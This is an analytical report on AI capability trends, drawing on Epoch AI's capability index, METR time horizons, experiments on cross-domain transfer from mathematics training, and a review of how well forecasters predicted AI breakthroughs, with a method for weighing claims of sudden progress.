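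On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the evidence strongly favoured an acceleration over a straight line. The reasoning split, a one-off jump followed by progress two to three times as fast, did best across the three. Several other accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the study doesn't establish the new rate precisely or rule out that it is still rising. The split also benefits from hindsight that these tests don't correct for, because Epoch AI chose it after reasoning models had already done well. A forecaster in June 2024 would have had little reason to propose it.

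The three measures that agree are not independent. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists most of the mathematics index's tests among the 59 that make up the ECI. Ho and colleagues found that their pooled capability score, on which the ECI builds, accounts for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. Because the three measures largely move together, their agreement is much weaker evidence than three separate accelerations would be.

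Scores on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. If so, the gains did not spread even to an unfamiliar kind of programming. But the WeirdML data cover only about one year before reasoning models, which makes a change in pace hard to detect.

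When Epoch AI looked for a general component in benchmark scores, WeirdML contributed slightly more to it than SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark. WeirdML is therefore an example of a test that follows general capability closely across models but does not show the acceleration.

Epoch AI warns that the three measures on which it found accelerating progress focus on programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately targeted. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

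### Whether the trend bent too early

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, using ECI scores up to December 2025, put the change of pace at 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview came out. The best score had been rising by 8.3 points a year and then rose by 15.5. The 90% interval for the date ran from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, so even its latest date is before the first reasoning models. On this evidence, reasoning models joined a faster trend that was already under way. (The same method dated a smaller acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024, just after o1-preview.)

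However, that analysis required its two straight lines to meet. If o1 brought a sudden jump, connected lines could only fit it by bending earlier. Epoch AI later drew separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models through ECI data from September 2026. The non-reasoning line rises by about 6 points a year and the reasoning line by about 14. On the day o1-preview came out, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the other. Extended backwards, the lines cross in about February 2024. A real jump in September 2024 could therefore look like a bend that spring.

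The scores of non-reasoning models are better evidence for the objection. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and almost a year later Claude 3 Opus had raised the record only to 126.5. Over the following year, non-reasoning models gained 11 points, reaching 137.6 with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The average of 6 points a year combines a nearly flat year with a fast one. The early scores are uncertain (the 90% interval for GPT-4 is more than 9 points wide), but the progress of non-reasoning models does seem to have sped up during 2024.

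Developers may have been using checkable rewards before their models wrote long reasoning, or better data may have helped. Epoch AI also cautions that "reasoning" is an imprecise label, because written reasoning appeared within a few months of companies spending more computing power on each answer and using reinforcement learning more heavily. The evidence for an acceleration in 2024 is much stronger than the evidence that one insight caused it.

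### The size of the jump

According to Epoch AI's September 2026 table, the best ECI score was 130.0 when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and 142.7 when OpenAI released o1 in December. That is a gain of 12.7 points in half a year, against about 4 expected at the earlier rate of 8.3 a year. By AI Impacts' method:

jump = 12.7 / 8.3 − 0.5 = about 1.0 year

The result depends on which earlier rate seems right.

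| Earlier trend | Points a year | How far o1 put the frontier ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning models, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6 | About a year and a half |
| Best scores before April 2024 | 8 | About a year |
| Non-reasoning models, February 2024 to February 2025 | 11 | About eight months |

This gain came in two steps. Against a trend of 8.3 points a year, o1-mini was about seven months ahead in September, and o1 added another five or six months in December. Each step alone was smaller than AlexNet's or AlphaGo's jump and far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

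The lead didn't last long either. GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI counts as a non-reasoning model, slightly outscored o1-mini less than six months after o1-mini's release. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed o1 at the end of March 2025.

The faster rate of improvement mattered more than the initial jump. By June 2026, the trend line for reasoning models was about 18 points above where the non-reasoning trend would have been. The jump accounts for 4.7 of those points and the faster rate for the other 13.5. A forecaster who predicted the jump but expected the old rate to resume would have missed most of the difference.

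All these comparisons assume that a point represents the same amount of progress at 128 as at 155, which *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes. METR's time horizons use a more natural unit, and their growth also sped up, so the acceleration is probably not just an artifact of Epoch AI's scale. The size of the jump in years is less certain.

### Levels and rates in nine benchmarks

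METR's original time horizons came from software and research tasks. In July 2025, its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks. The researchers estimated each model's horizon from a curve relating its success to task length. When they had only an overall score, they assumed that success fell with task length as it does on METR's own tasks.

Contest mathematics, science questions and programming all had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. METR's own software tasks were in the middle of that group, with a horizon of about 100 minutes that doubled about every four months. The horizon for one set of contest mathematics problems doubled about every three months.

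A time horizon that doubles every two months grows 64-fold in a year, while one that doubles every six months grows 4-fold. METR can reasonably call these rates similar given how noisy the data are, but progress may still differ greatly between domains.

Visual computer use, in which a model works from images of the screen, improved at about the same rate but was about two years behind, with horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. Poor control of the mouse may explain some of the gap. On one benchmark of this kind, more than 75% of the failures examined involved inaccurate clicks. But models did about as badly on a similar test that gave them the text structure of web pages instead of images.

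Driving improved much more slowly. METR took reports of how far Tesla's self-driving software travelled before a person took over, and converted the distance into time. A car's time horizon is the length of drive it has a 50% chance of completing without a failure, which is 42 minutes if failures come at random and average one an hour. Tesla's horizon doubled about every 20 months. At that rate it would grow a little more than twofold in two years, compared with 64-fold for a horizon that doubles every four months.

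This is good evidence that domains can improve at very different rates. But Tesla trains a separate system for driving, so the evidence doesn't show whether a language model trained to reason about mathematics also gets better at understanding traffic. METR adds that drivers may use the software mainly in conditions it can handle, and that Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla.

Some domains don't fit this kind of measurement. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Taken literally, the trend would give it a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. Longer videos don't make the questions much harder, so METR left video out of its main comparison.

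Several of the human times are also rough. Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself on 28 mathematics problems, of which he solved 24. He estimated the programming times from how long similar problems had taken him while preparing for job interviews. Neither the mathematics result nor the programming result is strong evidence on its own, though such errors affect the broad pattern less.

The choice of domains is a bigger problem. Nearly all the benchmarks are cheap to run and score, so developers can easily train models on similar tasks. People may also build benchmarks for skills that seem likely to improve soon. Management and nursing, which METR calls the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, are largely missing from the benchmarks. The comparison therefore can't show whether progress is equally fast in domains without convenient benchmarks.

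In a January 2026 update, METR said that horizons on its software tasks had grown about sixfold in nine months. It also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Visual computer use had roughly the same horizon in March 2025 and was improving quickly. With only one result for coffee, we can't tell whether physical tasks will improve as quickly. METR doesn't know whether domains with short horizons will catch up or stagnate.

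### One factor behind many scores

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A correlation of 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models identically. If reasoning models had improved only in domains where answers can be checked, the correlation between categories might have been much lower.

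Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain such correlations. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 models and ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac put the share at 65.6%. Epoch AI's analysis, which covered a wider range of tests, put it at about half.

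These shares depend on which tests and models the researchers include. The 75% result comes from ten well-known benchmarks, and the paper's interpretation is that many current tests measure much the same thing. If researchers added benchmarks for nursing, driving and cooking, the share could fall substantially without any model changing.

Even familiar tests show some signs of separate abilities. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that all the correlations between six major benchmarks were positive, but the correlation between a test of short programming tasks and a hard test of general knowledge was only 0.04. The paper interprets this as evidence that the two skills are nearly independent. However, it included pairs of tests with as few as five models in common. If this pair had only five, a measured correlation of 0.04 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from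 about −0.9 to 0.9.

Even a perfect general factor wouldn't show that domains were improving at the same speed. Suppose four successive models score 10, 30, 50 and 70 in mathematics and 10, 12, 14 and 16 in nursing. The correlation is 1, although mathematics scores rise ten times as fast. Factor analysis normally puts every test on a common scale first, which removes this difference. These studies can therefore help predict which of today's models will do best in nursing, but not how quickly nursing scores will rise.

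### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

Experiments can test more directly whether gains spread, because the researchers know which domain they trained on. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics alone. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct final answer, and another to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, after removing any with wrong answers. They then tested the copies on three groups of four benchmarks.

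| Average score on | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 53.8% | 49.8% |
| Other reasoning: science, code, planning, medicine | 30.2% | 51.0% | 45.3% |
| Tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions | 45.7% | 53.2% | 21.1% |

(The paper prints 60.0% for the reinforcement-learned copy on other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0%.)

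Both copies became much better at mathematics, but training by imitation cut the score on tasks that need little reasoning by more than half. Huan and colleagues also compared over 20 existing models and found that gains spread to other domains more consistently in those trained by reinforcement learning.

The likely reason they found is that imitation changes the model more than reinforcement learning does. In reinforcement learning, the model practises on answers it wrote itself, so training mostly changes how likely it is to say things it could already say. Imitation pushes it towards somebody else's wording. After reinforcement learning, the words whose ranking changed most were logical connectives such as "But" and "So". Imitation also changed the ranking of many words unrelated to the problem.

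Two-thirds of the 21-point gain on other reasoning comes from one planning benchmark, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, so the gain is weaker evidence of spread than it seems. Both copies trained by imitation improved even more on that benchmark. The original model had not been trained to follow instructions, so it may have scored low partly because it didn't answer in the expected form. On the other three tests, reinforcement learning raised scores by an average of 9.5 points, with gains of 15 points on science questions, 11 on code and less than 3 on a set of medical questions.

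Huan and colleagues also calculated a transferability index, which divides the average percentage improvement in other domains by the improvement in mathematics. The index can mislead when the mathematics gain is small. A third copy, which imitated shorter answers, had an index of 741.5 for other reasoning, compared with 79.6 for the reinforcement-learned copy. The third copy had improved less at other reasoning, reaching 45.2% compared with 51.0%. Its index was higher because its mathematics had hardly improved and the planning benchmark inflated its average improvement in other reasoning.

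In a second set of experiments, the gains spread much less. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 openly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the domains each model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. Results varied widely between models. One coding model gained 30 points in its own domain and lost 23 in others, while a mathematics model gained 5 points in mathematics and nearly 2 outside it.

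Those models differed in many ways besides their training domain, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model under otherwise identical conditions. One copy practised on mathematics, one on code and one on subjects such as law, finance and medicine, with 40,000 problems each. Training on mathematics or code improved performance on the other, but didn't reliably help with the third group of subjects. Training on the third group helped with mathematics and code, but didn't reliably carry over to other subjects within the group. The pattern held with a different reinforcement learning method, longer training and another starting model.

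The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Huan and colleagues began with a model that had not been trained to reason or follow instructions. Hu and colleagues used a small model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. A model may improve across many domains when it first learns to write out its reasoning, and then improve mainly in related domains with more practice in mathematics. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the models also differed almost tenfold in size. Both studies found that mathematics training helped much more with code than with medicine.

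Training on code and training on mathematics don't always help each other. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that mathematics training improved puzzle-solving but often reduced coding scores. Code training generally helped a model that could already follow instructions. But it made a model without that ability format its answers so rigidly that the grading program sometimes couldn't find them on other kinds of question. A change of format can therefore make gains seem to spread more or less than they do.

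According to *Where and What to Reward?*, research on reinforcement learning for reasoning mostly trains and tests models in domains where answers can be checked, so there is less evidence about other kinds of training. Hu and colleagues' result for law, finance and medicine suggests that gains from training on less structured tasks may spread further than gains from training on mathematics. That would count against the view that gains spread mainly from mathematics to other domains.

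These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and the largest developers train on many domains at once. The experiments show that reinforcement learning in one domain can improve performance in others, but they can't show how much of the leading models' progress came from this effect and how much from training on each domain directly.

### Comparing domains in 2026

The ECI shows no second acceleration in 2026. Its best score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That is about 15 points a year, close to the rate of 14 that began with the first reasoning models. The average could still be steady if one domain sped up while another slowed down.

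Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but its *Domain-specific ECI* warns against using them to compare long-term progress across domains. Each index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. If models had improved twice as much in mathematics as in software between those two releases, both indexes would still show a gain of 20 points. The cybersecurity index draws on 34 additional benchmarks but is scaled the same way, so a rise in it can't show that hacking skills are growing faster than mathematical ones.

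The separate indexes can show whether a company's models are unusually good or bad in a particular domain. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude did better in software and worse in mathematics than expected from their general scores. The mathematics gap may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general scores, while earlier versions were further behind. A developer can apparently improve its models in one checkable domain without improving them equally in another, then close the gap later.

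Time horizons are also a poor way to compare domains in 2026, because the best models are too capable for METR's software tasks to measure reliably. METR has warned since May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours are unreliable. If progress on software tasks sped up again past that point, the tests might not show it. METR also reports that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it, so high scores on checkable software tasks overstate how well models do software work in general.

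The mixed view fits these results best. Visual computer use improved about as fast as software despite its much lower level, which is hard to explain if every domain advances alone. The WeirdML results and the small gains in medicine after mathematics training are harder to reconcile with the general view. However, the mixed view predicts only that other domains will gain something, which is easier to get right than a specific amount.

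The biggest gap in the evidence is about when progress happened in domains where answers are hard to check. A new nursing benchmark could measure how good models are in 2026, but scores from older models would also be needed to show whether progress sped up in 2024. Researchers could get those scores by running several models from 2023 and early 2024 on the new benchmark, if those models were still available from their developers.

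## How well breakthroughs have been forecast

Since 2021, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's progress on mathematics and programming tests, though some expected far too much in 2025. Outside these tests, they have both overestimated and underestimated progress. A forecast can be wrong because an unexpected method appeared, because the forecaster assumed the wrong rate of progress, or because the measure was poor. Only errors caused by unexpected methods are good evidence that sudden insights drive progress.

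### A gold medal in mathematics

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found that they disagreed about how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their forecasts from November 2021. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the 2022 to 2025 contests would win gold at that contest, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

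In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Math Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said the company's model worked under the same rules as the students, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or the internet. Christiano accepted that he had lost.

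Yudkowsky's forecast was better than Christiano's, but he also thought an AI was unlikely to win a gold medal. One way to score the forecasts is to compare the probabilities they gave to what happened. Yudkowsky said 16% and Christiano said 8%, so someone who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gotten only 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky, because he gave that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky gave it 84%. An equally trusted forecaster who had said 50% would have gotten about three times as much weight as Yudkowsky after the AI won. Christiano thought it reasonable not to read much into the result, since each of them had spent at most a few hours on the question.

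Other people's forecasts varied widely. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with strong general forecasting records) gave gold by 2025 a 2.3% chance, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. One reader of Christiano's post said 30%, and another found a small betting market at 58% and bet against it until it fell to 40%.

Whether a forecast proved right also depended on the exact wording of the question. Christiano had given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of these contests. In 2024 a DeepMind system solved problem 6, usually the hardest, but failed problem 3, which counted as the hardest that year under a rule Christiano had set in advance. In 2025 neither company's model solved problem 6. Someone who correctly predicted a gold medal could still have lost money on another market, *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, which would pay out on "yes" only if one of two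 prize organisations recognised a winner. Late traders valued a "yes" at a tenth of a cent on the dollar.

Christiano had said in advance that an IMO gold medal would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he also said it would be a poor test of whether progress is smooth in fields where many people work, because few people had worked on automated theorem proving and there was almost no trend to extend. The medal was also not much of a jump. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. With a different set of problems, the same models might have missed gold, or earlier ones might have won it.

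### Three years early on MATH

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, began one of the longest-running comparisons of AI forecasts with actual results in August 2021. Through Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate forecasts, his group offered prizes for predicting the best scores on four benchmarks each June until 2025. One benchmark was MATH, a set of contest problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%.

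The forecasters expected a score of 12.7% by 30 June 2022 and just over 50% by 2025. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the score in June 2022 was 50.3%, so progress was three years ahead of the forecast. Google released the result, from a model called Minerva, on the day the question closed. A day earlier, the record was about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic.

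Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty people could express, which may have made the miss look worse. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, for a MATH forecast without that limit, and it gave only about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026. Steinhardt had also thought Hypermind's forecasters expected too much progress.

Forecasts for the other benchmarks had smaller errors. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, forecasters expected a top score of 57%, and the best model got about 68%. Models also improved somewhat faster than expected at recognising actions in videos, but more slowly than expected at recognising images subtly altered to fool them.

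New methods explain part of the MATH result. After the forecasters made their predictions, researchers showed that models do much better at mathematics when they write out their steps, and better still when they produce many answers and choose the most common one. Minerva used both methods. It was also a larger model and had extra training on mathematical text, both of which forecasters could have expected.

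They could also have allowed for more uncertainty, because when few people have tried a new benchmark, a low score is weak evidence that it will stay hard. One reader pointed out that scores on an earlier language test, LAMBADA, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release.

Steinhardt made his own forecast for the following year, and the best MATH score, 69.6%, fell close to the middle of his predicted range (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). He had listed most of the sources of improvement in advance, including larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, but forgot that developers would also train larger models on more text. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well, while Hypermind's forecasters were again too low on MMLU.

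### Different errors in different fields

The 2022 tournament that included the olympiad question had 169 participants and covered several fields. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the outcomes of the first 38 questions to resolve. For four AI measures, superforecasters gave the progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts gave it 24.6%.

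Forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but they removed only 0.01 million. These forecasters were therefore not too cautious about new technology in general. Carbon capture requires somebody to pay for and build a plant, whereas a benchmark score can rise as soon as a developer releases a better model.

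Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated other indicators, such as growth in computing power and research publications.

Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend. The questions somewhat favored the rule, because many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't clearly beat the rule.

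*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes scoring people on questions that resolve within 6 to 24 months and giving the more accurate ones more weight on longer-term questions. This seems sensible, but it may do little to settle disagreements about long-term risks, because accuracy on short-term questions in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with people's views on those risks.

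### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results of an AI Digest survey about 2025, which 421 people answered around the start of that year. Most of those with AI experience were fairly new to the field, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Starting level | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
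|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is an expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
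| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect, apparently in part because two errors cancelled out. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had raised the record from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the final score, and the median forecast made afterwards was about 10% above it. The 25% starting figure was also too high for a fair comparison, because it came from OpenAI's own test. Epoch AI, whose tests determined the outcome, never measured o3 above 18.7%.

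In early 2025 a writer for Epoch AI predicted that AI models would score 75% on FrontierMath and 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year. He expected developers to train the next models with about ten times more computing power, which he estimated would help as much as 17 months of better algorithms. He added ten months of further work on algorithms, for a total of 27 months of progress in less than a year. His method was reasonable, but his FrontierMath forecast was 34 percentage points too high.

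A later Epoch AI article explains why 75% had seemed plausible. About a quarter of FrontierMath's problems are at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could solve graduate-level problems might be expected to score around 75%. But the levels didn't reliably predict which problems models could solve, partly because models could guess some answers without a proper proof. The writer also thinks he gave too much weight to o3's sudden gain.

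The largest underestimate was for revenue. Many respondents assumed that the three companies' revenue would grow two to three times in a year, but it grew about 4.8 times. Although the $4.7 billion starting figure was out of date, even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. They judged their uncertainty well for programming, where they had a familiar benchmark to follow, and 87% of their ranges contained the result. For revenue, the measure closest to AI's effect on the economy, they were overconfident, and only 58% of their ranges did.

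### The expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked them how well AI would do on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

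The experts' forecasts were too low, but GPT-5.2's score does not show that programming ability advanced five years in a few weeks. One reader noted that the test had only 15 problems, so luck can raise the best score considerably. GPT-5.2 solved five (33%). Four earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. A model with a 20% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about one time in six. If six such models took the test, the chance that at least one would do so is about two in three.

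The panel more clearly assumed the wrong rate of progress when it forecast METR's time horizon. In April and May 2026, when the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours, panelists predicted what it would be by the end of the year. Experts expected 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

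The median expert's forecast implies that the horizon would double about every seven months. But METR had already reported sixfold growth in nine months, which is a doubling about every three and a half months. Even a slower pace, doubling every four months, would have taken the panel's starting point of 1.5 hours to about 6.4 hours by the end of the year. Forecasters could have predicted this by trusting recent data over the longer trend, without foreseeing a new idea.

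Trusting recent data too much also causes errors. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the author's probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. A later post on the same blog, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, moved the other way after several models beat expectations. Three months after the previous estimate, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. These forecasts haven't resolved, so the revisions show only how strongly a few new models can affect them.

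### Wrong rates and new ideas

The timing of an error can help identify its cause. If a forecaster assumed the wrong rate, the error should grow steadily. An unexpected method should make it jump, often on several benchmarks at once, while a faulty measure may affect only one benchmark. The MATH error of 2022 appeared in a day, and new methods were partly responsible. The errors in the panel's time horizon forecast and the revenue forecast look more like the result of assuming the wrong rate.

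The two causes overlap, because a new idea can also change the rate of progress. Reasoning models, which helped to win the olympiad gold, only appeared in 2024, so forecasters in 2021 had no trend in them to extend. Experts in 2026 had more than a year of data on these models. Unforeseen ideas therefore explain the misses of 2021 and 2022 better than those of 2026. A surprising score isn't always evidence of a sudden insight, especially when extending recent data would have predicted it.

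### "Moments" in robotics and materials science

Public claims about breakthroughs are usually harder to check than tournament forecasts. In January 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that the "ChatGPT moment" for general robotics was just around the corner. A year later he said it had arrived. Nvidia sells chips and simulation software to robot developers, so it benefits if they and their investors believe him.

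Huang didn't say how to measure his claim. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users within about two months, and robots had far fewer users in January 2026. The company 1X had begun taking orders for a $20,000 household robot three months earlier, but planned to have staff operate it remotely for chores it couldn't yet do. METR's estimated time horizon for making coffee was only about two minutes. Huang may have meant only that the research methods were ready. In that case low sales wouldn't prove him wrong, but buyers would also learn little from his claim about when a useful robot would arrive.

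In November 2023, DeepMind announced that its materials science system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising. The company equated this to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge, which would place it among the largest jumps on AI Impacts' list. DeepMind stood to benefit from another scientific success after AlphaFold, but it also published the most promising structures so that others could check them.

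The number of crystals predicted is a narrow measure of progress in materials. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of GNoME's structures, which is evidence that its predictions can be right. But the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the published list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Researchers at Berkeley reported that their robotic laboratory, described alongside GNoME, had made 41 new materials in 17 days. A group including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop rechecked the data and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials.

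AlphaFold was easier to judge than GNoME because the CASP contest checked its predictions against experimental results within months. Somebody still has to make most of GNoME's crystals and find uses for them, so useful products may come long after the impressive result, as with self-driving cars.

### AI models as forecasters

AI models might eventually predict breakthroughs better than people do. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on CUSP, a set of questions about 4,760 scientific events in eight disciplines, dating from January 2024 to March 2026. The models had to predict whether an advance would occur, which method would produce it and when it would appear. They also had to propose a method of their own.

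One event was a finding about painkillers that act on opioid receptors. GPT-5.4 predicted that nobody would report it by December 2025 and estimated November 2029 instead, but it appeared in December 2025. The model also chose the wrong method from four options.

The model did much better on methods overall, choosing the right one from four options 79.2% of the time, against 25% for guessing. It did much worse when it had to propose a method itself. Its proposals were often scientifically plausible, but they scored only 3.3 out of 10 for how closely they matched the method researchers had used.

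No model got more than 52.6% right on whether an advance would occur, while answering "no" every time would have scored 57%. But GPT-5.4 did almost as badly on events from before its training data ended, getting about 50% right. Many of the false statements were altered versions of real findings, so a model could fail by not knowing a detailed result, even one already published. So the near-chance scores are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than they seem.

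For dates, the researchers used the formula

score = e^(−0.1 × error in months)

A prediction that is three months off scores 0.74, and one that is a year off scores 0.30. The average score was 0.481 for AI, 0.272 for biology and 0.198 for chemistry. If every error within a field were the same size, those averages would correspond to errors of about 7, 13 and 16 months. All six models tended to predict dates that were too late. Always guessing the average date of the events would have beaten every model, though nobody could have known that date in advance.

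The selection of events probably explains some of the lateness. Suppose 100 possible advances each have a 10% chance of happening by March 2026. A good forecaster would predict a later date for all of them. About ten would happen by March 2026, and only those could enter the test, so the forecaster would seem too late every time. Wu and colleagues found that models dated the successes too late, but their results don't measure how well the models would date a list that also included failures.

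The researchers also compared GPT-4o with people on 100 AI events, giving both the same background evidence. People answered 73.0% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, and GPT-4o answered 52.5% correctly. On questions about choosing the method, people scored 67% and GPT-4o scored 40%. People also did better on questions about dates.

However, people answered after many of the events had happened. The researchers told them to skip any event they recognised, but someone who has forgotten a paper may still remember how the field developed. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, and it was far behind GPT-5.4 at choosing methods in the main test. The comparison also covered only AI, the field in which models were best at predicting dates. It doesn't show whether biologists or chemists would outperform newer models in their own fields.

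Newer AI systems have mostly been tested on forecasting general events, such as company results and elections. In Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*, a team of ten professional forecasters still beat the best AI systems on questions about January to May 2026. In July the Forecasting Research Institute claimed that AI had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) disputes what part of that test measures, because that part gives forecasters the current prediction-market price. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August, at least 442 would have done better on the market questions by copying that price.

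## How to weigh a claim that one insight will transform a field

A forecaster who hears that a new method will transform a field can work through the claim in five steps:

1. Write down the measure, the domain, the size of the change and the date.
2. Choose a reference class, meaning a set of past cases that resemble the claim, before checking how many of them jumped.
3. Estimate a base rate from those cases.
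4. Adjust it for evidence about this particular method.
5. Judge separately whether the gain would reach other domains.

The same impressive demonstration can justify a forecast of 2% or 34%, depending on the base rate. This is why the demonstration comes only at step 4, even though it is usually what made the news.

The base rate of jumps depends on the reference class, even within one set of data. Grace found about four times as many jumps per trend in measures of products, such as the height of buildings, as in technical measures, such as the temperature of superconductors. All ten trends that looked linear at some times and exponential at others had at least one jump, compared with about half of the twenty that kept a consistent shape. A benchmark's erratic past is therefore a reason to use a higher base rate, though part of the difference arises because a wrong guess about the trend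 can itself look like a jump.

### How the threshold changes the base rate

In AI Impacts' historical data, a clear jump worth a century of progress had a chance of about 0.1% a year per trend. Year-sized jumps in AI look far more common. The Epoch Capabilities Index had roughly one between March 2023 and September 2026, when the first reasoning models arrived. One jump in 3.5 years is 0.29 a year, and if jumps come at random, then:

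chance of at least one in a given year = 1 − e^(−0.29) = about 25%

The 25% figure is 250 times the 0.1% figure. A forecaster who uses 0.1% to dismiss a claim about a year-sized jump, or 25% to support one about a century-sized jump, makes a very large error before looking at any evidence.

The count also depends on how strictly people define a clear trend. Grace lists ten events with clear jumps of more than a century of progress. Lowering the threshold to ten years adds only five more, but accepting jumps from unclear trends adds another 48.

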